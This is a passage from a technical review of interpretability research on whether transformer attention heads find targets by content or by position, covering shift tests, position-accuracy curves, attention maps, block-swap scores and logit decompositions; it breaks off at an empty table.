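Such shifts also happen in ordinary use. Software that runs several prompts at once may pad the shorter ones on the left, and if it counts the padding when numbering positions, the real text starts at a later index. This padding caused the same losses in the models with absolute encodings.

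The near-zero changes above for RoPE and ALiBi depend on precise arithmetic, and Zhang and colleagues used 32-bit numbers to get them. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, the ALiBi models lost 0.28 to 0.36 in accuracy at a shift of 1,024, because their rounding errors grow with the index. All but one of the RoPE models stayed within 0.022 of their unshifted accuracy, and the exception could barely do the tasks in bf16 even without a shift. *When Precision Meets Position* (2024) traced the small bf16 discrepancies in a Llama 2 model mainly to the first token.

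We learn little about how a RoPE model finds its target when it passes this test. Shifting every index by the same amount leaves all the relative offsets unchanged, so the attention weights also stay the same, apart from rounding. A head that always attends to the previous token and a head that matches names would both pass. Sinha and colleagues noted that their method does not apply to relative encodings.

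A test for these models has to change the distances. Zhang and colleagues did this by keeping the first part of the prompt at its original indices and shifting the rest later. The resulting gap increases the distance between the two parts, as filler before the question would, but without adding text. A gap of 64 changed accuracy by as much as 0.44. Across all gap sizes, the change was statistically significant in 63 of 64 tests of RoPE models and 19 of 20 tests of ALiBi models.

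Distance therefore matters to these models, but the result has several possible explanations. A head may read at a fixed offset, or it may match content less strongly as the distance grows. The gap may also disrupt an earlier layer that combines neighbouring tokens, since position numbers in ordinary text have no gaps.

Adding real text at the front can have effects that renumbering does not, because it changes which token comes first. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) found that models reproduced memorised passages most readily from short prefixes at the beginning of the context window, the text a model can process at once. Recall dropped sharply when the prefixes came later, which the paper attributes to models relying heavily on the earliest tokens.

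### Counting back and matching letters

Another approach is to tell the model which rule to use and measure how well it follows that rule. Urrutia and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models one-step versions of their number and letter tasks. The number task requires counting back, and the letter task requires finding the token that starts with the last letter of the query. For "a4 b3 c2 d1 fc", the answer to the letter task is "c2".

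The prompts explained the rule, gave three worked examples and asked for only the answer. Urrutia and colleagues turned reasoning off, so the models could not work through the problem before answering. They ran the test five times with new lists of 12 to 300 tokens. The table gives the average accuracy at four of these lengths.

| Model | Task | 12 tokens | 32 tokens | 100 tokens | 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
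| GPT 5.4 | Number | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| GPT 5.4 | Letter | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| GPT 5.5 | Number | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| GPT 5.5 | Letter | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Number | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Letter | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

At 100 tokens, all three models scored below 0.1 on the number task and above 0.65 on the letter task. At 300 tokens, their scores on the number task were close to the score from guessing randomly among 26 letters. Urrutia and colleagues had predicted such a gap from a theorem about how well each kind of head can single out its target in longer inputs.

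GPT 5.4 gives the clearest evidence that length is responsible, because it did both tasks almost perfectly at 12 tokens. The other two models were already much worse at the number task than at the letter task in the shortest lists. The selection of models also favoured the letter task. Urrutia and colleagues excluded GPT 4.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek v4 Pro for scoring below 85% on it at 16 tokens, but set no minimum for the number task. A longer list also leaves room for larger numbers, so the model may have to count further.

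These results concern answers that a model gives in one step. A model that can write out its work could number the items first and then look up the right number, which turns counting into content matching. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 wrote out chains of thought on the longer lists despite the instructions, so Urrutia and colleagues left them out.

In both tasks the prompt specifies the rule, so the scores measure what a model can do on request. They don't show which rule it uses for a question like "What does Joe love?", where either would work. The scores are some evidence against these models finding distant facts by counting back an exact number of tokens, but a head could still use an offset internally even if the model can't follow one as an instruction.

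### Accuracy by position

Researchers can also place the target at many points in a long input and plot accuracy against its position. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) produced the best-known curves of this kind in *Lost in the Middle*. They gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that passage through the list. The curves were usually U-shaped, with accuracy highest when the passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by more than 20% in the worst cases. With 20 or 30 passages, it sometimes did worse than the 56.1% it achieved with no passages.

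Liu and colleagues then used a task that did not require understanding text. They gave the models up to 300 pairs of random keys and values and asked for the value of one key. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length, but several other models again did worst when the requested pair was in the middle. A 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% at its worst position with 300 pairs. It scored 100% when the requested key appeared before the data as well as after it. When the key appears only after the data, the causal mask prevents the model from using it while processing the data. Repeating the key at the front makes it available. The same change did little for the questions about Wikipedia passages.

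The shape of the curve varies between models. Liu and colleagues found that Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters did better with later passages, while the versions with 13 and 70 billion had U-shaped curves. *HELMET* (2024) tested models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that they generally did best with information near the end, and often did better with information in the middle than at the start. Training can also change the curve. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) found that the Hunyuan-A13B model's weakness in the middle shrank considerably as it trained on longer texts.

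### How one head can produce a U or an inverted U

Urrutia and colleagues (2025) found both shapes in one-layer models with a single RoPE angle. Accuracy was lowest in the middle of the list when the angle was too small for the index task, in which the model must return the symbol at a given index. It was highest in the middle when the angle was too large for the retrieval task, in which the model must match a letter.

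Their Theorem 7 derives the same two shapes for the attention weight on the target. With the index head's logit of $\cos(\theta(j-i))$ for slot $i$ and a target in slot $j$, the target's own logit is always 1, and its weight is

$$w(j) = \frac{e}{\sum_i e^{\cos(\theta(j-i))}}$$

Only the softmax denominator changes as the target moves. With a small angle, slots close to the target have logits almost as high as the target's. A target in the middle gets the smallest share of the attention because it has such slots on both sides, while a target at either end has them on only one.

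For the retrieval task, Urrutia and colleagues prove the result in a simplified case where every earlier token is identical except the target, the query occupies the last of $n$ slots, and the angle is $\pi/n$. This angle is too large for the head to ignore position. If the head keeps the target's logit as far above zero as possible and all the others as far below zero as possible, a target in slot $j$ has logit $\sin(\pi j/n)$ and an ordinary token there has logit $-\sin(\pi j/n)$. Content and position together therefore separate the target from the other tokens most in the middle, where the sine reaches 1, and less towards either end.

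The table gives the weight on the target for five slots, with $\theta$ = 0.5 for the index head and $n$ = 6 for the retrieval head. The calculation excludes the query's own token.

| Head | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index head with a small angle | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Retrieval head with a large angle | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

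### Whether the curve identifies a mechanism

Theorem 7 doesn't support the inference that a U-shaped curve always means position-based attention and an inverted U always means content-based attention. The theorem describes one head with an unsuitable angle, while a language model combines many heads, layers and angles. It also concerns attention weights, and accuracy can stay at 100% while the weight on the target varies, as long as the later steps still pick out the right token.

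Several other processes can produce a U-shaped curve. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found one in how models use a group index. In lists of 20 clauses, the index largely determined the answer near the beginning and end, but it accounted for only about 20% of the models' behaviour in the middle, where the signal spread over neighbouring clauses and the models relied more on other information.

The demands of training can have the same effect. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 words. One task was to recall the whole list in any order, and another was to recall only the last few words. GPT-2 models that learned both tasks together developed a U-shaped curve. Disrupting the attention sinks removed the advantage for early words but did not harm recall of the last few. A recurrent network, which processes its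 input one step at a time, also favoured early words, but T5, whose encoder can attend in both directions, did not.

The architecture may favour the two ends of the input even before training. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) calculated how strongly each input token influences the output of an untrained Transformer with no position encoding. The causal mask gives early tokens more routes to the output, and the residual stream gives the last token a direct one, so the influence curve is U-shaped before the model has learned to find anything by content or by position.

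Researchers still debate how far this explains trained models. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) combined the effects of the mask, the residual stream and the position encoding, and closely matched the measured influence of input tokens in 30 combinations of models and datasets. Huan and Yuan (2026) concluded in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* that neither the mask nor the residual connections alone would force a U-shape.

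Some drops in accuracy are unrelated to finding the target. In one of Liu and colleagues' key-value tests, the model LongChat-13B did badly when the requested pair came first. They found that it tended to write code to look up the key instead of giving the value.

A flat curve is just as hard to interpret. A model that matches the key directly could produce one, but so could a positional head with a suitable angle, if an earlier step gave it the target's index. Either mechanism could explain Claude-1.3's nearly perfect scores on the key-value task.

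## Reading attention maps, and permuting the input to interpret them

Mechanisms that produce the same answers can attend to different tokens, so researchers who have a model's weights often look at its attention maps. A map is usually a grid with a row for each query token, a column for each earlier token, and brighter cells for larger attention weights. A bright cell on the target shows that the head attended to the target on that input, but not how the head found it. If the target is in slot five of every input, a content head and a positional head both have a bright cell there, and adding more such inputs doesn't distinguish them.

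### Four heads that attend to a codeword

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a 51-million-parameter GPT-2-type model on short stories. About a tenth of the training sequences contained a secret code, followed by filler and a final request for the code. The code was a single token from a list of 512. In one training run, four of the sixteen heads in the first layer attended strongly to the code when the model was about to answer, giving it 42, 43, 76 and 95 times the weight of an average other token. The ratios for the other twelve heads ranged from 2 to 18.

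The ratios are high partly because the other tokens received an average weight of only about 0.003. The weights on the codeword were between 0.14 and 0.27, so most of the attention in all four heads went to other tokens.

The codeword did move between examples. Its distance from the question ranged from 5 to 30 tokens, and Xu measured the weight on the codeword wherever it was in each example. If all 26 distances were equally common, no head could have reached these averages by relative offset alone. Such a head gives the token at distance $g$ a fixed weight $w(g)$, and these weights can't add up to more than 1, so its average weight on the codeword is

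$$\frac{1}{26}\sum_{g=5}^{30} w(g) \le \frac{1}{26} \approx 0.04$$

The measured averages are about four to seven times higher.

Absolute index is harder to rule out. If the same number of tokens had come before the codeword in every example, a head that always reads that index would have found it every time, even as the question moved. Xu writes that the codewords appeared at different positions, which counts against this explanation. But the published weights are averages over 200 examples and don't show how attention changed with the codeword's index or distance.

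Because these heads are in the first layer, the codeword's key contains only its own embedding and its position vector, so the heads can't recognise the code by the words "The secret code is" in front of it. They must use the identity of the codeword tokens, their position, or both. A head that used both could still have a high average weight on the codeword, but that weight would drop at some positions.

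The model's errors don't show whether its heads attend by content or by position either. When Xu used longer distances and added distracting tokens, accuracy was 0.22, compared with 0.84 on the ordinary test at the same point in training. Heads that depend on position could cause this drop, but so could content heads that attend to the distractors. In a similar experiment in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (Xu, 2026), accuracy at unseen distances rose and fell during training and ended below 0.20.

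Xu had picked out the four heads by their participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions a head's output takes across examples. The ratio rose from about 2 to more than 20 as the model learned the task, and Xu interpreted this as attention becoming dependent on content. However, a head that always reads one slot also produces varied outputs, as with the city records, so the rise is compatible with finding the codeword by either content or position.

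### Averaging maps over many inputs

Researchers often average attention maps over many inputs, and the result depends on how they line the inputs up. Suppose four inputs each have four tokens before the query, with the target in slot 1 of the first input, slot 2 of the second, and so on. For simplicity, no head attends to the query's own token. A content head gives the target a weight of 0.85 and every other token 0.05. A positional head gives slot 2 a weight of 0.85 and every other slot 0.05. A uniform head gives every token 0.25.

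| Head | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Target, wherever it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Positional | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Averaging attention by slot makes the content head look exactly like the uniform head, even though that head attends to the target every time. Aligning the inputs by role, so that the targets share a column, reveals the content head but makes the positional head look uniform. We need both averages to tell the three heads apart.

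Even a high average weight on the target can mislead if the target rarely moves. If the target is in slot 2 in nine inputs out of ten, the positional head's average weight on it is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.77, even though the weight is only 0.05 when the target is elsewhere. Reporting the weight separately for each target location is therefore safer.

Averaging maps over inputs of different lengths can also blur a head's pattern. Suppose a head gives all its attention to the token just before the query, and three inputs have 4, 5 and 6 tokens before the query. If we number the slots from the start and count missing slots as zero, the average map shows a weight of 1/3 at each of slots 4, 5 and 6. If we count back from the query, it shows a weight of 1 at an offset of one. When clauses vary in length, a head that reads by group index may look blurred in both maps, and its pattern would be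 clear only if we lined up the inputs clause by clause.

Looking at a single query position can also confuse relative position with absolute position. For a query at index 255, the previous token is always the token at index 254. Xu labelled heads in a 124-million-parameter model at that query index, then repeated the labelling at four earlier ones. Seven of the nine heads labelled as attending to the previous token kept that label at every index, as did 11 of the 14 labelled as attending to the query's own token.

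### Scoring a head by swapping blocks

Aligning maps by role requires knowing which token is the target. Urrutia and colleagues developed a pair of scores that don't depend on this. They swap parts of the input and measure whether a head's attention stays in place or moves with the swapped text, as follows:

1. Divide the input into blocks, for example one statement per block. Average the attention weights from the final token over each block, and call the average for block $i$ $d_i$.
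2. Swap two blocks, $i$ and $j$, and compute the averages $d'_i$ and $d'_j$ at the same two places. If the blocks differ in length, the boundaries move with them.
3. Write the averages before the swap as $v_{ij} = (d_i, d_j)$ and those after it as $v'_{ij} = (d'_i, d'_j)$.
4. Compare $v'_{ij}$ with $v_{ij}$, which is what a positional head would give, and with the reversed vector $v_{ji} = (d_j, d_i)$, which is what a symbolic head would give.
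5. Average each comparison over the swaps.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and, since attention weights are never negative, it can't fall below 0. The two scores are

$$s_{\text{pos}} = \sum_{\text{swaps}} \alpha_{ij}\cos(v'_{ij}, v_{ij}), \qquad s_{\text{sym}} = \sum_{\text{swaps}} \alpha_{ij}\cos(v'_{ij}, v_{ji})$$

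The earlier example with tokens A, B and C shows how the scores work if we treat each token as a block and swap B and C, which start in slots 2 and 3.

| Head | Weights on slots 2 and 3 before | Weights on slots 2 and 3 after | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | 0.94, 0.05 | 0.94, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Content | 0.94, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.94 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Mixed | 0.94, 0.05 | 0.26, 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.95 |

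The scores agree with the formal definitions for the first two heads and put the mixed head close to symbolic.

The factor $\alpha_{ij}$ gives more influence to swaps between blocks with very different weights, because swapping two blocks that both get little attention reveals almost nothing. It is a softmax over the swaps, applied to $|d_i - d_j|/\tau$, where the researcher chooses $\tau$. With $\tau$ = 0.01, a swap between blocks whose weights differ by 0.05 counts about 134 times as much as one where they differ by 0.001. With $\tau$ = 1, the two swaps count almost equally.

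If a head gives all blocks the same weight before and after every swap, both scores are 1. High values on both therefore usually indicate evenly spread attention, as the exclusion theorem suggests. Urrutia and colleagues (2026) trained models on number and letter chains and saw high values on both scores at the start of training, when the models' parameters were still random. As accuracy approached its maximum, each head came to have one high score and one low score.

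Cosine similarity also ignores the overall size of the weights. If a head gives 99% of its attention to the start token, the scores for the remaining blocks describe only the other 1%. These scores may still be useful if that 1% carries the information the model needs, but they can make a head that hardly attends to the blocks look strongly positional or symbolic.

### Swapping the prompt or the vectors

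The results also depend on whether the researcher swaps the vectors just before they enter the head or rearranges the prompt and reruns the whole model. In the first layer of a RoPE model, the two methods are equivalent because the vectors there are token embeddings. In later layers, they can lead to different classifications of the same head, as with the head that matches position tags.

Suppose a model is answering a question about a named person, and four heads in a deep layer each find the statement about that person in a different way. A researcher swaps the positions of that statement and another of the same length.

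| What the head attends to | Swapping vectors at the head | Swapping statements in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed distance back, using RoPE | Positional | Positional |
| Whatever an earlier layer tagged as the second statement | Symbolic | Positional |
| The slot where an earlier head found the name, using RoPE | Positional | Symbolic |
| The vector that contains the name | Symbolic | Symbolic |

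The second and third heads change category because their attention depends partly on what an earlier layer computes, and that layer runs again only when the prompt is rearranged.

The papers don't make clear which method produced the published scores. In their appendix, Urrutia and colleagues give formulas that swap the vectors entering a head, which the main text takes from the previous layer. But when they describe the experiment there, they write that they generated alternative inputs by exchanging pairs of statements, which suggests that they rearranged the prompt. Their 2026 paper also refers to permuting input tokens. Neither paper states explicitly whether the earlier layers ran again after each swap.

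Heads with a symbolic score in a late layer could therefore include the second type if the score came from swapping vectors, or the third type if it came from rearranging prompts. Position would help either type find its target. Using both methods on the same heads would show which ones change category.

### Scores in trained language models

Urrutia and colleagues first applied the scores to Gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with 26 layers of eight heads each. Each prompt contained 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person's favourite colour. They treated each statement as a block and chose nine evenly spaced blocks to swap and to ask about. The appendix describes swaps between all nine blocks but reports nine rearrangements per question, whereas swapping every pair would give 36.

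Heads tended to have high positional scores in early layers and to be more symbolic in late ones. This is consistent with a mechanism like induction heads, in which an early head gathers information from a neighbouring token and a later head matches it by content. Xu found some support for this in the attention maps of three models with about a billion active parameters. Heads that attend mainly to the previous token were most common in the first four layers, although the most selective ones in two of the models, OLMo and OLMoE, were in the twelfth and ninth layers.

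The scores also changed with the position of the queried statement. When the question asked about the first statement, symbolic behaviour predominated across the model's heads. As the queried statement moved towards the end of the list, the balance gradually shifted towards positional behaviour. A preference for recent text may explain some of this. A head that always favours the end of the list attends to the right statement when the question asks about the last one, and its attention stays at the end after a swap, so it looks positional. Whatever the cause, a label such as "symbolic head" is incomplete unless it specifies the queried position.

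Urrutia and colleagues also found that the two scores were negatively correlated across heads, and took this as strong empirical support for their exclusion principle. But their scoring method makes such a correlation likely. When one of the two swapped blocks has nearly all of the pair's attention, the positional and symbolic scores are close to the cosine and sine of the same angle. Their squares therefore sum to about 1, so one score must fall as the other rises. For the mixed head above, 0.39² + 0.95² is about 1.05. The correlation does suggest that many heads focus on particular blocks, since heads with uniform attention would score high on both.

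They repeated the analysis on four other instruction-tuned models, which differ in size and layout:

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 24 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 28 | 12 |

In all four, symbolic behaviour again predominated when the question was about the first statement, and the scores changed with the queried statement's position. The 2026 paper summarises the earlier results as showing positional heads in early layers and symbolic heads in deeper layers of "many real models". That evidence comes from five models of roughly 3 billion parameters or fewer, all tested on lists of names and colours. It doesn't show that the pattern holds in much larger models, or in tasks where names don't identify the target.

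### Heavy attention without useful content

Neither attention maps nor permutation scores show what a head copies from the token it attends to. Attention sinks, for example, receive a great deal of attention but may hold little information about the text. Ruscio and colleagues tested this on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 64 Wikipedia passages. They trained classifiers to guess which of four topics a passage was about from the model's vector at a single position, and random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25.

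Ruscio and colleagues report that in all three models, the classifier's accuracy at the positions with the most attention was no better than chance. In three layers of Qwen, the position with the most attention had an average weight of 0.95 to 0.99 in the strongest head, but accuracy there was only 0.22. In Mistral, the classifier identified the topic most accurately, at 0.40 to 0.42, from positions whose average weight in the strongest head was only 0.003 to 0.006, close to an even share of attention in a 256-token passage.

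Their results are not entirely consistent. In a second experiment, where they moved or replaced the start token, accuracies at the sinks ranged from 0.31 to 0.37. With only 64 passages, such a score varies randomly by about 0.05 in either direction, so the lower values could easily be chance, but the higher ones are less likely to be.

For Llama and Mistral, the causal mask is a stronger argument than the classifiers. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector can't contain anything about the text that follows. Ruscio and colleagues found that when the automatic start token came first, its vector was identical across eight different prompts at every layer they measured. That vector therefore can't identify a passage's topic, and the accuracies of 0.31 and 0.34 they report for the start token in its usual place must come from noise or the test procedure.

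Qwen has no automatic start token, so its attention sink is the first token of the text, which can carry some information. In two heads in an early layer, the identity of that token explained 91% and 86% of the variation along the main direction of the head's output. A head that attends heavily to the sink can therefore pass on which token began the text, even when the model needs a fact from somewhere else.

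For the same reason, a small weight can matter more than a large one. Suppose a head in a Llama model gives the start token a weight of 0.95 and the target 0.05 on every input. The value at the start token never changes, so all the variation in the head's output comes from the target. The map would show the head attending mostly to the start token, although the head could be performing the readout.

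## Splitting attention scores into content and position terms

Softmax combines a head's logits to produce its attention weights, so the weights are hard to separate into content and position terms. The logits are easier to separate because each one is a sum. In some models, we can split that sum into a content term, which would move with the earlier token if we swapped it with another, and a position term, which would stay at the original position. The split lets us predict how a swap would change the head's attention and see which parts of the query and key produce the change.

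### Four terms in the first layer

In a model with learned absolute encodings, the vector that reaches the first layer at index $i$ is the token embedding plus the position vector, $e_i + p_i$. If we ignore the normalisation step that most models apply first, the dot product of a query and a key has the four terms that Kazemnejad and colleagues wrote out, with $M = W_Q^\top W_K$:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \underbrace{e_i^\top M e_j}_{\text{content–content}} + \underbrace{e_i^\top M p_j}_{\text{content–position}} + \underbrace{p_i^\top M e_j}_{\text{position–content}} + \underbrace{p_i^\top M p_j}_{\text{position–position}}$$

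Each name lists the query's part first, then the key's. The table shows what a head could do if only one term were large.

| Term | What it depends on | What a head could do with it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Content–content | The current token and the earlier token | At "=", attend to digits wherever they are |
| Content–position | The current token and the earlier slot | At "3", attend to slot 3 whatever it holds |
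| Position–content | The current index and the earlier token | At index 10, attend to names wherever they are |
| Position–position | The two indices | At every token, attend to the previous one |

When two earlier tokens swap places and the query stays fixed, the terms containing $e_j$ move with the tokens, and the terms containing $p_j$ stay with the slots. Suppose a record has a name, a city and a job in slots 1, 2 and 3. A head's content terms add 2 to the logit of the city, and its position terms add 2 to the logit of slot 2. The city has a logit of 4 and a weight of 0.96. If the city and the job swap places, the two tokens each have a logit of 2 and a weight of 0.47.

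The four terms are not unique. Adding the same vector to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position vector leaves each sum $e_i + p_i$ unchanged, but moves part of the score from some terms to others. Comparing the sizes of the terms therefore requires a convention, such as making the position vectors average to zero. The choice does not affect the predicted result of a swap, because for a given query it changes the content part of every earlier token's logit by the same amount, and adding a constant to all the logits does not change the softmax output.

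### Positional kernels in GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small adds position vectors in this way, but it rescales each token's vector to a standard length before passing it to a head. The rescaling depends on the token and its position together, so the keys no longer split exactly into content and position parts. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) approximates each first-layer key as the sum of two such parts. The content part is calculated by rescaling each earlier token as if it were at the query's index, and the position part by using a typical embedding length instead of the token's own. In the six heads studied, attention calculated from the approximate keys typically differed from the real attention by about 5% of the total weight.

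Softmax turns a sum in the logit into a product in the weight. The weight on the token in slot $j$ is therefore

$$w_j = \frac{\text{pos}_j \times \text{content}_j}{\sum_{\ell} \text{pos}_\ell \times \text{content}_\ell}$$

$\text{content}_j$ is the exponential of the content part of the logit, and $\text{pos}_j$ is the softmax of the position parts alone. Gibson calls the list of $\text{pos}$ values the head's positional kernel. These are the attention weights the head would have if the content part were the same for every token.

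For example, a head might have a kernel of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 over three slots. Token B has a content factor of 8, and the other two tokens have a factor of 1.

| Place of B | Weight on slot 1 | Weight on slot 2 | Weight on slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Slot 2 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Slot 3 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

The head attends most to B in every row, but B's weight doubles between the first slot and the last.

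Gibson found three types of kernel in GPT-2 Small's first layer. Local kernels concentrate on nearby tokens, slowly decaying kernels spread over a long stretch of text with somewhat more weight on recent tokens, and uniform kernels weight all earlier positions about equally. The kernels tend to keep their shape as the query moves along the text, so these heads respond to relative offset even though GPT-2's position vectors encode absolute positions. The shape also depends only weakly on the current token, which suggests that the position–position term matters much more here than the content–position term.

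A kernel describes where a head attends by default, and content can override it. If the kernel is uniform, any focus in the attention must come from content. A local kernel favors nearby tokens, so a distant token needs a stronger content match to get the same weight. For example, if the kernel is 1,000 times larger at the previous token than at a token 50 places back, the distant token's content logit must be 6.9 higher to make up the difference.

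Some heads have a broad kernel and respond only weakly to content. They average over many tokens, weighted mainly by position, rather than singling out one. Gibson combined six heads with slowly decaying kernels and showed that together they approximate a weighted summary of the surrounding text. This summary helped identify neurons that respond to the type of text. One neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. "Favour" and "BBC" raise its input, while "favor" and "Texas" lower it.

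### Splitting a RoPE logit by frequency

RoPE rotates pairs of coordinates, each pair at its own frequency, instead of adding position vectors, and the logit is a sum with one term per pair. Urrutia and colleagues treated each pair as a small head. They converted the logits that the pair would produce alone into attention weights, then calculated its positional and symbolic scores from block swaps. Each head in Gemma-2-2b-it has 256 coordinates, and so 128 frequencies.

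Pairs with relatively high frequencies tended to behave positionally, while those with low frequencies tended to behave symbolically. At the highest frequencies, some heads scored high on both measures, which indicates nearly uniform attention. Barbero and colleagues had already linked high frequencies to positional patterns and low frequencies to semantic ones in particular heads of Gemma 7B. Urrutia and colleagues extended the finding to every head and layer of Gemma-2-2b-it and reported similar analyses of Llama and Qwen models.

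The head examined most closely, the first in layer 12, scored fairly high on both measures overall. Most of the length of its keys was in the lowest frequencies, where the head behaved symbolically, and some was spread over the intermediate ones. At one frequency where the head behaved positionally, its queries and keys resembled those of a small model that was trained on the index task and whose keys all point in the same direction.

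Whether a pair selects by content or by position depends on the keys and the prompt length as well as the pair's frequency. Even in a fast pair, the key's length and starting direction can depend on the token. A pair slow enough for position to have little effect in a short prompt may turn substantially in a long one. For example, a pair that turns by 0.01 radians per token turns by 0.1 radians over ten tokens, but by 10 radians, more than one and a half circles, over a thousand. Gemma's slowest pair turns by about 0.86 radians over 8,000 tokens, which reduces the contribution of a perfectly aligned query and key to 65% of its value at distance zero.

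The number of positional frequencies in a head is also a poor guide to how the head behaves. The head sums the logits from its dimension pairs before softmax, so a few pairs with long query and key vectors can outweigh dozens of others. A pair that would give uniform attention by itself adds almost the same amount to every logit, so it hardly changes the attention weights.

### A head that matches brackets

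Pythia-1B, an open language model, applies RoPE to only 64 of the 256 coordinates in each query and key. Each attention logit is therefore exactly the sum of a term from the rotated coordinates and a term from the unrotated ones. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) used this split in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* to study a head in layer 14 that helps the model close brackets.

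The inputs are nested strings of four types of bracket. A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. After "( [ ] { }", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is ")", so the target is the "(" at the start. After "( [ ] {", the only one allowed is "}", so the target is the latest token, "{". A head that always looked a fixed distance back would often miss. The model got 61.4% of closing brackets right in one set of tests. Removing from this head's output the directions that distinguish the four closing brackets lowered the model's accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, so the model uses what the head retrieves.

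Ji and colleagues recalculated the head's attention from each part of the logit and checked whether the largest weight fell on the matching opening bracket. They averaged the results over targets 2 to 24 tokens away.

| Coordinates used | Largest weight on the matching bracket |
|---|---|
| All 256 | 17.57% |
| 192 unrotated | 15.27% |
| 64 rotated | 0.041% |

The unrotated coordinates alone keep 87% of the full head's success rate. The full head's rate is itself modest, since its largest weight is on some other token more than four times out of five. The rotated coordinates alone succeed less often than a random pick from the 80-token test window, which would be right 1.25% of the time, so they must consistently favour other positions.

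It may still help the head choose between similar brackets. The full head does slightly better than the unrotated coordinates alone, and an example with invented logits shows how this can happen.

| Token | Unrotated part | Rotated part | Full logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching bracket | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| An earlier opening bracket | 3.2 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| The latest token | −2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The unrotated part alone would select the earlier bracket, and the rotated part alone would select the latest token, but their sum selects the correct token. A part can therefore score low on its own and still be useful.

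Ji and colleagues also changed the key's content while keeping its position. They replaced the key at the matching bracket with the key of a different type of opening bracket at the same position in another string. Over 6,212 replacements, average attention to that position fell from 0.1833 to 0.0632, a drop of 65.5%. A purely positional head would have shown no change. The remaining attention could come from position or from features that all opening brackets share.

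The key swap is stronger evidence for content than the split is, because unrotated coordinates can also carry a position tag from an earlier layer. Ji and colleagues found directions in Pythia's residual stream that vary with position. The replacement key came from the same position and would normally carry the same tag, so the tag is unlikely to explain the drop. But the two brackets may have differed in more than type, such as in how deeply they were nested or whether they were already closed. The swap shows that the head responds to information in the key, but not that bracket type is the only information it uses.

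### Why the split gets harder in deeper layers

The number of terms grows quickly with depth. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) counts the embeddings that accumulate in the residual stream in a simple case, where each head attends to a single earlier token and copies its vector. A vector starts as the sum of one token embedding and one position embedding. It contains four embeddings after one head and eight after two, half of them for tokens and half for positions. Each copied embedding occupies its own set of directions, where a later head can read it.

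The dot product of two such vectors has 8 × 8 = 64 terms instead of four, and the labels "content" and "position" no longer fit all of them. For example, in an induction circuit that copies the position of the earlier A, a later term depends on a position that the model computed by matching content. Real models are more complicated, because their heads mix many tokens and their MLPs combine the results in ways that don't reduce to a sum.

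Heads that track position can further mix content and position in attention scores. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, predicted each head's output from its average attention between pairs of token types, which leaves out where the tokens are in a particular text. Ranking heads by how far their real output differed from this prediction revealed both heads that track position and heads that track content. If a position-tracking head writes a position tag into the residual stream, a later head can match that tag in its keys as if it were content.

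The position information can also be in the query. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) studied how a RoPE model that fills in missing amino acids in proteins predicts methionine, the usual first amino acid, at the start of a sequence. A head in layer 6 makes the final readout from the start token. Several heads in earlier layers encode the missing amino acid's position in that head's query. Giving these earlier heads the rotations they would have at the first position made the model increasingly predict methionine in the middle of proteins as well.

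This example shows how RoPE can supply an absolute index. The start token is always in the same place, so a token's distance from it gives the token's index. The earlier heads can detect that distance through RoPE and pass it on through the residual stream. Splitting only the layer 6 head's own logit would miss the step where position entered.

### Where RoPE models get absolute position

Ruscio and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the absolute-position effect in RoPE models comes from the causal mask and how much from the residual stream. They repeated their measurement without the mask, so every token could attend to the whole passage.

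The table gives the extra variance in the logits that absolute position explains beyond relative offset, averaged over heads.

| Model | All queries, with mask | All queries, without mask | First five queries, with mask | First five queries, without mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
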